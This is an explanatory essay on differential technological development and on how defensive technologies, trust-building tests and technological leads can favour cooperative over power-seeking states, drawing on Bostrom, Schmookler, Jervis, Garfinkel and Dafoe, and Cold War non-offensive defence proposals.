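# Differential technological development: building technologies that favour cooperative over power-seeking actors

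## What it means for a technology to favour cooperative actors

Differential technological development is a strategy for managing dangerous inventions by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want governments, funders and companies to speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that threaten them, so that, for example, a vaccine exists before anyone can build the pathogen. Most writing on the strategy focuses on the technologies themselves, but a narrower version also considers who holds them. It aims to strengthen groups that want to live and trade in peace against groups that want to dominate, either by choosing technologies that suit the peaceful groups better or by making sure those groups get new technologies first.

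A cooperative actor here is a state, firm or group that seeks gains through agreement and does not attack or coerce others even when it could. The condition "even when it could" matters because a group that is peaceful only for lack of an army has not yet shown what it would do with one. A power-seeking actor seeks control over others and will use force, threats or deception to get it.

### Bostrom's definition

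The term "differential technological development" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom argued that if a technology is profitable and needs neither rare materials nor a large factory, someone will probably break a ban on it, because the world has many independent powers and nobody watches all of them. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could end humanity if the ban is on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. People can still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so Bostrom proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", with priority for any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology,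 that would mean speeding up work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying warfare agents for as long as possible.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) finds this too dismissive of bans. House locks won't stop a determined burglar, but people sensibly fit them anyway. Nielsen also thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too costly to pursue. Bostrom's definition allows for such opposition, since half of it concerns slowing dangerous work.

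After his examples, Bostrom adds that work that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security "unless done by countries we identify as responsible", in which case it is good to the extent that it increases "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Before this qualification, one could classify vaccines as helpful and warfare agents as harmful without knowing who owned them. With it, the same rocket engine is an improvement in one country's hands and, by the same reasoning, a setback in another's.

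A country can be "responsible" in Bostrom's sense without always being cooperative in the sense defined above. Bostrom imagined a world in which dangerous nanobots were much easier to build than any defence against them. Responsible nations would agree on limits and monitoring, press the rest to join, and as a last resort use force against a state that refused, treating its decision to go ahead without regulation as an act of aggression. They would then be coercing a country that had attacked nobody, which may be justified because the alternative is probably the destruction of humankind.

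### The parable of the tribes

The best-known explanation of why it matters so much which groups a technology helps comes from *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), by the American writer Andrew Schmookler. The book, which predates Bostrom's paper, is about why civilisation has served human needs so poorly.

In Schmookler's account, hunting and gathering bands lived within natural limits. Civilised societies could keep growing in population and territory, and in a finite world they ran into one another. They had no higher authority to restrain them, so power began to matter. Schmookler defines power as "the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another".

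Imagine a group of tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all can live in peace. Suppose that all but one do, and that one wants to conquer. It attacks a neighbour, kills the people and takes the land. It defeats another, subjugates the people and remakes their society to serve its own. Another tribe sees what is coming and flees to a remote, poor country, and its old home becomes part of the growing empire. The last tribe fights back and succeeds, but only by matching whatever made the aggressor strong, in weapons or in organisation, and so it comes to resemble the aggressor.

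The four outcomes are destruction, absorption, flight and imitation, and the ways of power spread in all four. The first three enlarge the conqueror's territory. Imitation doesn't, but it is the most disturbing because the peaceful way of life disappears without any conquest. Power spreads because peace needs everyone's consent, whereas, in Schmookler's words, "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power".

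Repeated over centuries, this becomes what Schmookler calls the selection for power, in which competition spreads the ways of the most powerful groups, whatever most people want. The process does not require people to love power. Schmookler compares it with the moths that darkened over generations in sooty Britain because predators ate the pale ones. A society shaped by the struggle need not make power its main concern, just as the moths did not live to be dark. The process is also slow, and weak societies may survive beside strong ones for generations, until the strong neighbour attacks them, as Rome did in Italy, or a distant power reaches them, as Europeans did in North America. It has no limit, because rivals keep inventing, and a country with only the might of ancient Rome would not be safe today.

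The parable is a thought experiment whose conclusion follows from its premises, so it cannot by itself show that history worked this way. As evidence, Schmookler points to civilisations that arose more or less independently in the Old World and the New and developed along similar lines. That pattern alone cannot show what caused it. It fits the theory but would also fit others, and Schmookler concedes that many of the changes that made societies stronger also helped them do things unrelated to rivalry. Schmookler also does not claim that selection for power explains everything. Antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty, for example, spread because people wanted them.

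Schmookler also concedes that selection for power favours whatever makes a society strong, whether it helps or harms people. Feeding people well and keeping order help a society compete, so these habits spread along with harsher ones. Technology has a large influence on what makes a society strong at a given time, and therefore on which habits spread.

This is why people look for a fifth outcome, in which the threatened tribe survives and keeps its land and self-government without becoming a copy of its attacker. The parable rules this out with the premise that only power can stop power, and that a tribe must transform itself to gain enough of it. That may be true of a tribe facing mounted archers on an open plain, but it is much less obviously true of one that can hold a mountain pass with a cheap wall and part-time guards. How much a society must change to defend itself is an empirical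 question, and the answer depends on the technology available.

In his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg traces this idea to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught siege defence to threatened cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg notes that teaching siege defence is unlikely to abolish war. But it taught cities to defend themselves without teaching them to conquer others, which is the property the fifth outcome needs.

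Besides building walls, cooperative groups could protect themselves by forming alliances. In the parable, each tribe meets the aggressor alone, and none of the four outcomes is an alliance, perhaps because wary neighbours have trouble trusting one. Verification tools, which check whether another party is keeping an agreement, could make such a pact easier to sustain. Neither option is always available. How easily a group can defend itself depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent it. Even a wall built only for defence can create a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to be safe make the other side less safe.

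### Advantage by nature and advantage by access

A technology can favour cooperative actors in two quite different ways, and a lock and its key show the difference.

A technology favours cooperative actors by nature if it helps them more than power-seeking actors even when both have it. Door locks are an example. Burglars can buy them too, but locking their own doors does little to help them get through anyone else's, so households still gain from living in a world with locks. A technology favours cooperative actors by access if it helps them because they get it first or because others are denied it. A door key works just as well for a thief as for the owner, so the owner benefits only while no thief has a copy.

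A quick test is to imagine that everyone on earth has the technology tomorrow. If peaceful actors would still be better placed than before, the technology itself favours them; if not, their advantage came from how it was distributed. Bostrom's clause about responsible countries is entirely about access, since it concerns work that helps attack and defence equally, and such work favours peaceful actors only because they are the ones who have it.

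Advantage by nature survives theft, copying and sale, so nobody has to police who owns the technology. Advantage by access lasts only for the lead time, the period before rivals have something comparable, and someone has to guard the technology throughout. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to restrict technologies and found no completely effective ban, but he found that restrictions are more likely to work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible installations, if few people want it, or if one authority can decide and enforce. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to restrict. Their general secrets got out, but the materials and engineering remained hard to come by, and political pressure did more than law to keep the number of owners down.

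Some leads do last. Nielsen's example is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks rivals could take well over a decade to replicate what ASML does, and notes that insiders give confident but conflicting explanations of why it would take so long.

How people distribute a technology can also change which kind of advantage it gives. Nielsen points out that a government that withholds a vaccine from one population has in effect turned it into a weapon, even though a vaccine looks like a clear case of advantage by nature, since it protects whoever receives it and injures nobody. A vaccinated army could even release the disease. Many important technologies are dual use, meaning that people can use them to protect or to harm, or to cooperate or to coerce. The terms on which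 these technologies are distributed may determine whom they favour.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

The distinction between nature and access concerns who gains from a technology. A second framework deals with how one technology changes the danger from another. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed it in *Differential technology development* (2022) and published the final version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They tried to turn Bostrom's idea into a working principle for research funders and regulators. Their model case is climate policy, where governments reduced the harm from fossil fuels partly by speeding up the development of technologies that could replace them.

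In their own summary of the paper the authors distinguish four categories. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm gradually or could cause a catastrophe. The other three reduce risk:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, gives the example of equipment that captures carbon at a fossil-fuel power plant, and another from the 1960s, the coded locks that began to make unauthorised use of nuclear weapons harder.
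- Defensive technologies lower the danger and leave the risky technology as it is. Sandberg puts seat belts and airbags here, on the ground that the basic car stays the same, though one could argue that a car with airbags is a modified car.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels.

People use timing to act on all four categories, so it is not a fifth. The paper's first version describes the whole principle as using risk-reducing interactions between technologies "by affecting their relative timing". Sandberg uses a counterfactual to show how much timing can matter. Vaccines did not have to come after long-distance sea travel, and if they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics. Order also matters because the technology that arrives first tends to attract the investment, set the standard and shape the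 regulations that later ones face. Safety features that engineers add late often do little. For example, the American military resented the nuclear locks, put off fitting them properly for years, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Solar power shows how people can change the timing on purpose. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so early purchases, even at uncompetitive prices, bring forward the day when solar becomes cheaper than coal. Sandberg adds an argument about the number of actors that is almost a reply to Schmookler. When many actors could each release something dangerous, one misjudgement is enough to release it, so the risk rises with every actor added. The same reasoning applies to protection, since one funder who sees the value of a defensive project is enough to get it built, even if most others wrongly pass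 it over.

The approach requires some ability to foresee what a technology will do and some ability to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", a modest claim that is probably right. Predictions can fail, as when Hiram Maxim, asked whether the machine gun would make war more terrible, replied that it would make war impossible. In practice, delaying a technology is harder than foreseeing its effects. Sandbrink and colleagues warn, in a passage quoted in the forum essay *Thinking Out Loud*, that delay may be difficult where no single actor or small coordinating group leads the field.

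The four categories don't specify whose risk a technology reduces. An air-defence system is a defensive technology whether it shields a city from an invader or the invader's own capital from reprisal. The same essay raises a milder version of this worry, that a country with good protection may pursue a more aggressive development programme than it would if it had to bear the consequences. So a technology can pass the Sandbrink test by lowering the danger from another technology and still help the wrong side. Jessica Wen (2024), in an overview also called *Differential technology development*, quotes a line closer to the question of actors, that what matters about a technology includes when it is developed, "by whom, and in what context".

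### Conduct, and who judges it

"Cooperative" and "power-seeking" describe what actors do, not permanent traits or two fixed camps of governments. The followers of Mo Zi opposed wars of conquest and helped their victims, but the peaceful order they wanted was, as Sandberg notes, authoritarian. A state can keep every treaty with its neighbours while terrorising its own citizens, and a free society can bully weaker countries. Schmookler likewise counts feudal lords and Stalin among the power-seekers because they won the struggle for power within their own societies. A technology that strengthens a government against foreign attack may also strengthen it against its own people.

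Actors' conduct also changes, sometimes because of the technology. The tribe that imitates its attacker, for example, was peaceful at the start. An actor that behaved well among equals may behave differently with a ten-year lead, so its earlier record is only partial evidence of what it will do.

Support for the existing order is not a reliable measure of cooperativeness, because the incumbent may be a power-seeking actor, like the empire in the parable. *Beyond defensive technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether an invention upsets the status quo is a separate question from whether it favours attack or defence, and that a disruptive invention can help either the incumbent or the underdog.

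Somebody therefore has to judge which actors are cooperative, and the judge is seldom neutral. Bostrom wrote of "countries we identify as responsible", and acknowledged in the same paper that how much "we" can affect depends on how one defines "we". A rival government could use the same sentence and reach the opposite list. Nielsen recommends regularly reassessing which technologies are protective and drawing on independent evaluators. That advice applies at least as well to deciding which actors are cooperative.

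A policy that restricts access to a technology depends on judging people correctly. If it picks the wrong recipients, it gives the technology to a power-seeking actor and withholds it from the others. A policy that promotes technologies that by nature favour cooperative actors can tolerate far more error about people, because these technologies would help the peaceful even if everyone had them. But it depends on judging the technology correctly, and people can be confident and wrong about that, as Maxim was about the machine gun.

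## How technology shifts the contest between peaceful and power-seeking groups

Technology could help a peaceful group avoid the fate of Schmookler's tribes in three ways. It could make defence require fewer resources, so that the group can protect itself without reorganising its whole life around war. It could help peaceful groups recognise which neighbours they can trust, so that they can trade and form alliances with less fear of betrayal. Or peaceful groups could get the technology first, which would give them a temporary lead. The first two advantages can come from the nature of the technology itself, while the third depends on who has access to it.

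### Four worlds

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained how defence and recognition interact. He wanted to know why countries content with what they have still arm against one another and sometimes fight. A large part of his answer was the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy large enough to do that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet before the First World War, the British saw it only as a threat.

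A British army memorandum of 1903 illustrates the reasoning. Its author compared three cases for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain, but that was still much better than letting Russia build alone, so the author favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum left out the case in which neither side builds.

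How badly this security dilemma bites depends, in Jervis's account, on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. That covers both money (does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack?) and timing (with the forces already in place, is it better to strike first or to wait?). The money question mostly affects arms races, while the timing question affects what happens in a crisis. The other thing is whether outsiders can tell a defensive force from an offensive one. Together they give four possible worlds:

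| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive forces look alike** | Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors to be safe. Arms races and first strikes are likely. | The dilemma is milder. Peaceful states can probably all be fairly safe at once. |
| **Defensive and offensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show what they are by what they buy, but aggression may still pay. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

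Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right. Walls and ditches usually made attacking harder than defending, but the armies behind them could also march out to attack. His only example for the bottom left is a hypothetical in which nuclear powers keep their missiles on submarines and have become very good at hunting each other's submarines.

Before 1914, military technology favoured Europe's peaceful states, but it did not help them because leaders misjudged it. Trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, yet leaders behaved as if they were in the top left. They expected the next war to be short and decisive, as Bismarck's had been, and believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Jervis argues that Europe would have been in the bottom right, the safest of the four, if its leaders had understood their weapons.

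The most clearly defensive technologies are those that can't move, such as forts, which can't be used to occupy another country. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours used, which made supplying an invasion harder in either direction. But aggressors want protection too. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had finished its western fortifications, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could not enter German territory, and would change their foreign policies. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft weapons, which seem about as defensive as a weapon can be. Having defences is therefore weak evidence that a state is peaceful, and going without offensive weapons is better evidence. Jervis notes that France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, but Germany needed them whatever France did, because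 it had no other chance of breaking through the French lines.

### What cheaper defence is worth

A small model puts numbers on the advantage of defence. A power-seeking state with 30 units of arms is thinking of attacking a cooperative neighbour. Call the attacker's arms *a* and the defender's arms *p*. The attack succeeds with probability

*a* / (*a* + *d* · *p*)

where *d*, the defence multiplier, is the number of units of attacking arms that one unit of defending arms can match. Winning is worth 100 to the attacker, and the war costs it 40 whether it wins or loses.

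The attacker expects to gain 100 times its chance of winning, minus 40, so it has no reason to attack if that chance is 40% or less. The defender therefore needs enough arms to bring 30/(30 + *d* · *p*) down to 0.4. That means 30 + *d* · *p* = 75, so *d* · *p* = 45. The defender must spend 45 when *d* = 1, but only 9 when *d* = 5.

This difference affects how much a peaceful state must imitate an aggressor to defend itself. Suppose the units are percentages of each society's annual output. At *d* = 1, the peaceful state must devote 45% of its output to arms, 1.5 times the aggressor's share. It probably could not do this without conscription, heavy taxes and a government powerful enough to impose both. At *d* = 5, it spends less than a third of what the aggressor spends, leaving more of its output for other uses. In an arms race, the defender must add 1.5 units for each unit the aggressor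 adds at *d* = 1, but only 0.3 at *d* = 5.

If the arms can also be used for attack, spending 45 makes the peaceful state a potential threat to its neighbour. It could attack the neighbour's 30 units and win with probability 45/75, or 60%, for an expected gain of 60 at a cost of 40. It may not intend to attack, but the neighbour can't know that. If both states face the same prize and the same cost of war, each is deterred only when its arms are no more than two-thirds of *d* times the other's. At *d* = 1 each would need at least a third fewer arms than the other, which is impossible. Both can be safe only if *d* is at least 1.5. At *d* = 5 both are safe as long as neither has more than about 3.3 times the other's arms, which leaves a wide margin for mistakes and suspicion.

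The multiplier also applies when the aggressor is defending, which can erode the benefit. An aggressor's cost of war depends partly on the prospect of a counter-attack. If better defences at home cut that cost from 40 to 20, the neighbour needs 24 units instead of 9. If the cost falls below about 12, the neighbour needs more than the 45 it started with. Germany's western forts had a similar effect.

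Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. An aggressor who thinks *d* is 1 when it is really 5 will estimate a 77% chance of defeating a neighbour with 9 units, when the true chance is 40%. He attacks because of this error, and both sides suffer for it, as they did in 1914.

### Recognising a trustworthy partner

Defence helps a group that has to face an aggressor alone, while the ability to recognise trustworthy partners helps groups find each other. In a second model, everyone meets a random partner and chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. Half the population are defectors, who always defect. The other half are cooperators, who cooperate only with partners who pass a test of trustworthiness.

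Take a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, and suppose its errors are independent. When two cooperators meet, there are four possibilities:

- Both pass (81% of meetings), and each gets 3.
- The first trusts the second, but the second wrongly rejects the first (9%), so the first gets 0.
- The reverse happens (9%), and the first gets 5.
- Both wrongly reject each other (1%), and each gets 1.

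That averages 2.89. A cooperator who meets a defector spots it 90% of the time and gets 1, and otherwise gets 0, for an average of 0.9. Since half of all partners are of each type, cooperators average 1.895. Defectors fool a cooperator 10% of the time, which gives them 1.4 from those meetings, and they get 1 from each other, so they average 1.2. The same steps with a test that is no better than a coin toss give the opposite ranking:

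| | Test right 50% of the time | Test right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 2.25 | 2.89 |
| Cooperator meets defector | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Cooperators' average** | **1.375** | **1.895** |
| Defector meets cooperator | 3 | 1.4 |
| Defector meets defector | 1 | 1 |
| **Defectors' average** | **2** | **1.2** |

The two types do equally well when the test is right about 68% of the time. If successful groups grow or others copy them, cooperation spreads when the test is more accurate than that, and exploitation spreads when it is less accurate. This holds even if the defectors have the test too, because in the model they defect against everyone and gain nothing from knowing whom to trust. Outside the model, a power-seeking actor could use that knowledge to pick its victims.

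If defectors learn to fake the test, they overtake the cooperators once they can pass about 38% of the time. If they pass 90% of the time, as often as genuine cooperators do, defectors average 2.8 and cooperators 1.495. The cooperators may keep using the test even though it mainly benefits defectors, because everyone would get only 1 if the cooperators trusted nobody.

A good test therefore has to measure something that an aggressor would find hard to fake. Signing a peace treaty does little to hinder an aggressor, whereas Germany could not have fought its war without tanks. Some scholars doubt that even weapons are good evidence of intent. "Offensive realists" hold that states can rarely be sure of one another's intentions and so compete for power. Blagden (2021) reports in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that they see no hope of signalling peaceful intent through military posture,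 because aggressors have every incentive to disguise their aims. Even a correct result can go out of date. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is peaceful today may have leaders with different aims in ten years. Arms inspection can help detect hidden weapons, but it cannot rule out a later change in intentions.

Strong defences make recognition easier, because a state that can survive a mistake has more time to judge. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until a troublemaker had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor was unmistakable, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Better protection has a similar effect in the second model. If it raises the victim's payoff from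 0 to 0.5 and cuts the exploiter's from 5 to 4, the test needs to be right only about 62% of the time for cooperators to keep up.

### Using a lead before it ends

A technological lead works differently, and the defence model shows why it is easy to waste. When *d* = 1, the peaceful state needs 45 units. If it alone has a technology that triples the worth of all its arms, it needs only 15. When the aggressor gets the same technology some years later, its 30 units count as 90, and the peaceful state needs 45 again. If the peaceful state has meanwhile let its forces shrink to 15, the aggressor has a 67% chance of winning and will attack, leaving the peaceful state worse off than if nobody had invented the technology.

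Suppose instead that it used those years to build fortifications that raise *d* to 5. When the aggressor catches up, the peaceful state needs only 9 units. It has turned an advantage by access into an advantage by nature. It could also use the time to secure something else that outlasts the head start, such as an agreement that both sides can check or an alliance formed while the state still has a lot to offer.

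A technological lead matters more when the other side is more vulnerable. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that letting the Soviets get the bomb first made catastrophe "all but certain". Jervis uses the dispute to show how a margin of safety lets a state avoid matching every move. Likewise, if a cooperative country's rivals think its lead will leave them defenceless, they may race harder or attack before it gains that lead, and assurances of good intentions will do little to reassure them.

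### When more spending helps the attacker

In the defence model, only the ratio of the two sides' arms matters, so doubling both leaves the attacker's chance of winning unchanged. This convenient assumption may well be false. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that many standard definitions of the offence-defence balance contain it, and give reasons to think that the balance shifts as both sides invest more.

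A wall along half of a country's border is close to useless because an attacker can walk around it, while a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of that in its 1940 plan.

In their invasion model, the attacker can strike at any of ten points, each point has room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point, where it faces a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender then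 has half a unit at every point, enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search at random. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. This assumes, optimistically, that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If their tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better.

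The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship defending against missiles can do this, because too many interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of missiles that hit. They think swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate, but they are far from sure.

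A technology may favour different sides as it improves. A tool that finds software flaws can favour attackers while it is mediocre and defenders once it is excellent. A programme to help peaceful groups by developing such a tool could therefore do harm if it stopped halfway, though finishing the tool would undo that harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect these shifts to matter more as conflict becomes more automated, because software costs almost nothing to copy and drones may become cheap to build.

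Defenders are also not always the peaceful side. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their invasion model with the Normandy landings, where the Allies kept the landing site secret and so forced the Germans to spread out their troops. Much larger armies on both sides would have favoured the defenders, in this case the German army occupying France.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, found another case in which a shift towards defence can do harm. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, and somewhat better when it has a large one, because wars are then smaller, shorter and less costly. The worked example suggests how this could happen. At *d* = 0.5, the defender must spend 90 to be safe, which a society producing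 100 could just manage, at ruinous expense. At *d* = 0.25, it would need 180, so it can't deter the attack and may as well save its money. But its chance of being conquered is higher, so the savings are worth little if the aim is to keep peaceful groups in existence.

### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Some critics object that scholars have no agreed definition of the offense-defense balance and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann respond to both objections in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* They define the balance as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's, which makes it clearer what to measure, but not how to measure it before a war.

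Experts have a poor record of predicting whether military technology will favour attack or defence. In 1914 most leaders expected attack to dominate, but the war settled into trenches. Between the wars Britain and France expected more trench warfare and were unprepared for the Blitzkrieg. After the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, early analyses concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but further study raised enough doubt that Jervis declined to say which side had the advantage. A funder choosing between technologies doesn't need to know exactly how much each one helps attack or defence, but does need to know which it helps more, and experts with a great deal at stake misjudged this before both world wars.

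Sorting weapons into defensive and offensive ones has caused just as much argument. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga told an interwar disarmament conference that whether a weapon was defensive or offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly belonged on one side or the other, even if there was no fine line between them. Simon seems right about forts and heavy mobile guns, but his reply is less help with general-purpose technologies. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that an AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another, depending on what it can do, who has access to it, how the developer releases it and what safeguards it has. If so, people can only sometimes favour defence by choosing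 which AI technology to build, and they also have to pay attention to the terms on which others get it.

### Competition pushes back

Even a correct choice of technology may not last, because competition can force groups to abandon it, as in Schmookler's selection for power. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and co-wrote both papers on the balance, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology drives history more than human choices do. Critics of that view say that technology only opens a door. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

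Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. He says the government gathered everyone who knew how to make firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, until the country lost the technology. This lasted about two centuries. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Within 15 years a revolution had begun to modernise the country, and some decades later Japan was fighting for control of Asia. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could do without firearms for so long because it was an island. In the defence model, the sea gave Japan a very large *d*, so it could be safe with few arms. Steamships cut *d* sharply, and Japan survived by imitating the Western powers, including their conquests.

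One well-chosen case can't establish a general rule, and Dafoe says that most cases are less clear-cut. Milner and Solstad offer wider support in *Technological Change and the International System*, where they argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology because they don't want to be vulnerable to attack or coercion.

Dafoe also doubts steering for reasons other than military pressure. Someone who wants to change the order of inventions has to find two workable paths and foresee where each leads. Companies already pay well to know which paths are workable, and foreseeing where they lead is even harder. Extra effort may also replace work that others would have done anyway. For example, researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of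 its answers. Chatbots would be poor products without this or a similar technique, so Dafoe suspects that companies might have invented it within perhaps two years if the safety researchers had not.

He nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that differential technological development is a very important idea, and he rejects the conclusion that nothing can be steered. Competition limits which ways of life can last and spread, but people still choose within those limits, and in a crisis the ideas and character of a few people can matter a great deal. Military competition has also weakened in modern times. He advises putting effort where the system won't cancel it out. That could mean acting before a country commits large sums to one kind of infrastructure, or doing safety work that the market won't supply in time, like inventing the seat belt before the car.

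Dafoe's argument counts most against policies that ask a group to give up something useful or that keep it from rivals, since the rivals then have every reason to get hold of it. It counts much less against cheap defence, which competition will help to spread, because a state that ignores a technology with *d* = 5 spends 45 on safety while its neighbours spend 9. Recognition probably needs support at the start, because a lone cooperator with an excellent test has nobody to recognise. In the model with 90% accuracy, cooperators fall behind defectors whenever they make up less than about 6% of the population. Above that share they pull ahead, and competition starts to work in their favour.

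## Defensive armies and missile shields

Sandberg suggests that the Mohists, followers of Mo Zi who taught siege defence in China's Warring States era, may have been the first people to speed up some technologies to limit the harm from others. The book named after Mo Zi has chapters on countering ladders, tunnels and flooding, and it tells how he stopped a war. The engineer Gongshu Ban had built scaling ladders for the large state of Chu to use against the small state of Song. Mo Zi walked for ten days to the Chu capital, laid his belt on the ground as a city wall and invited Gongshu Ban to besiege it in miniature. Gongshu Ban tried nine methods of attack, and all of them failed. He then hinted at one more, which Mo Zi understood to be killing him. Mo Zi told the king that this would fail too, because 300 of his followers were already on Song's walls with his equipment. The king called off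 the attack.

The story may be a legend, but it shows what the Mohists were trying to do. Nothing Mo Zi brought to Song could threaten Chu, and Chu's king learned before attacking that he would fail. Despite the Mohists' efforts, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC, and the Mohist school died out not long afterwards.

In the twentieth century people made two much larger attempts to make war unprofitable through defence. One was a plan to rebuild Europe's armies so that they could fight only at home, and the other was a shield against nuclear missiles.

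### Armies that can only defend

In the early 1980s NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across a divided Germany. The Pact had more tanks, and NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons if it could not otherwise stop them. NATO was also adopting plans to strike reinforcements far behind the front. Its planners saw these strikes as defensive, but a Soviet general could see the same aircraft and missiles as the start of an invasion. The public dispute over American preparations to station new intermediate-range nuclear missiles in western Europe prompted many proposals for a different kind of army. Peace researchers called the idea non-offensive defence, meaning a defence that rules out armed attack on other states.

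Horst Afheldt, a West German researcher, wanted to replace armoured divisions with small infantry teams spread across the country. Each team would defend a small area it knew well, hiding there with anti-tank missiles and supported by short-range rockets. An invading column would lose vehicles in every area it crossed without finding an army it could defeat. The teams would also be too scattered to be worth attacking with a nuclear weapon. Because they had no heavy vehicles and each was trained for a single area, they would be of little use for invading East Germany.

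The Danish researcher Anders Boserup gave the idea a general condition. Two rivals are both safe when each side's defence is stronger than the other side's attack:

*defence of A* > *attack of B*, and *defence of B* > *attack of A*

Equal numbers of tanks don't guarantee this, since two equal armies may each do better by striking first. The defence model from the previous section shows how Boserup's condition can help. At *d* = 1, two states with 30 units of arms each are both unsafe, because an attack by either has a 50% chance of success, and attacking is worthwhile above 40%. Suppose each converts half its arms into forces that can fight only on home ground. Each can then attack with 15 units but still defend with 30, so an attack has only a 33% chance of success and is no longer worthwhile. Both states become safe without disarming or inventing a better weapon.

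Bjørn Møller, a Danish political scientist, compared the various designs. He later explored how they might work outside Europe in a chapter of *Non-Offensive Defense in the Middle East*, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In Møller's view, whether an army is defensive depends on its structure as a whole. A tank is of little use for conquest if the army has no bridging equipment, no fuel trucks to follow it and no air cover beyond the border.

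That approach allowed for designs that kept some tanks. *The spiderweb defense*, a 1988 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described one that combined static light infantry with light and heavy armoured formations. The web would consist of 450 dispersed infantry battalions, about 300,000 West German soldiers, who would slow and exhaust an invader. Armoured "spiders" would then destroy the forces caught in the web. The spiders would depend on the web for supplies and information, so they would be strong inside it but weak outside it.

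NATO's governments and most of its officers were not persuaded. They expected massed artillery and armour to break through a thin net of infantry. West Germany was narrow and crowded, so letting an invader in to wear him down meant fighting in German towns. They also objected that an attacker who need not fear a counter-attack can choose the time and place, risk only the troops he sends, and keep whatever he takes. The spiders partly met this objection because they could counter-attack locally, but they could not have forced the Soviet Union to give back a province it had already fortified. Some also worried that restructuring would weaken the American commitment to defend Europe.

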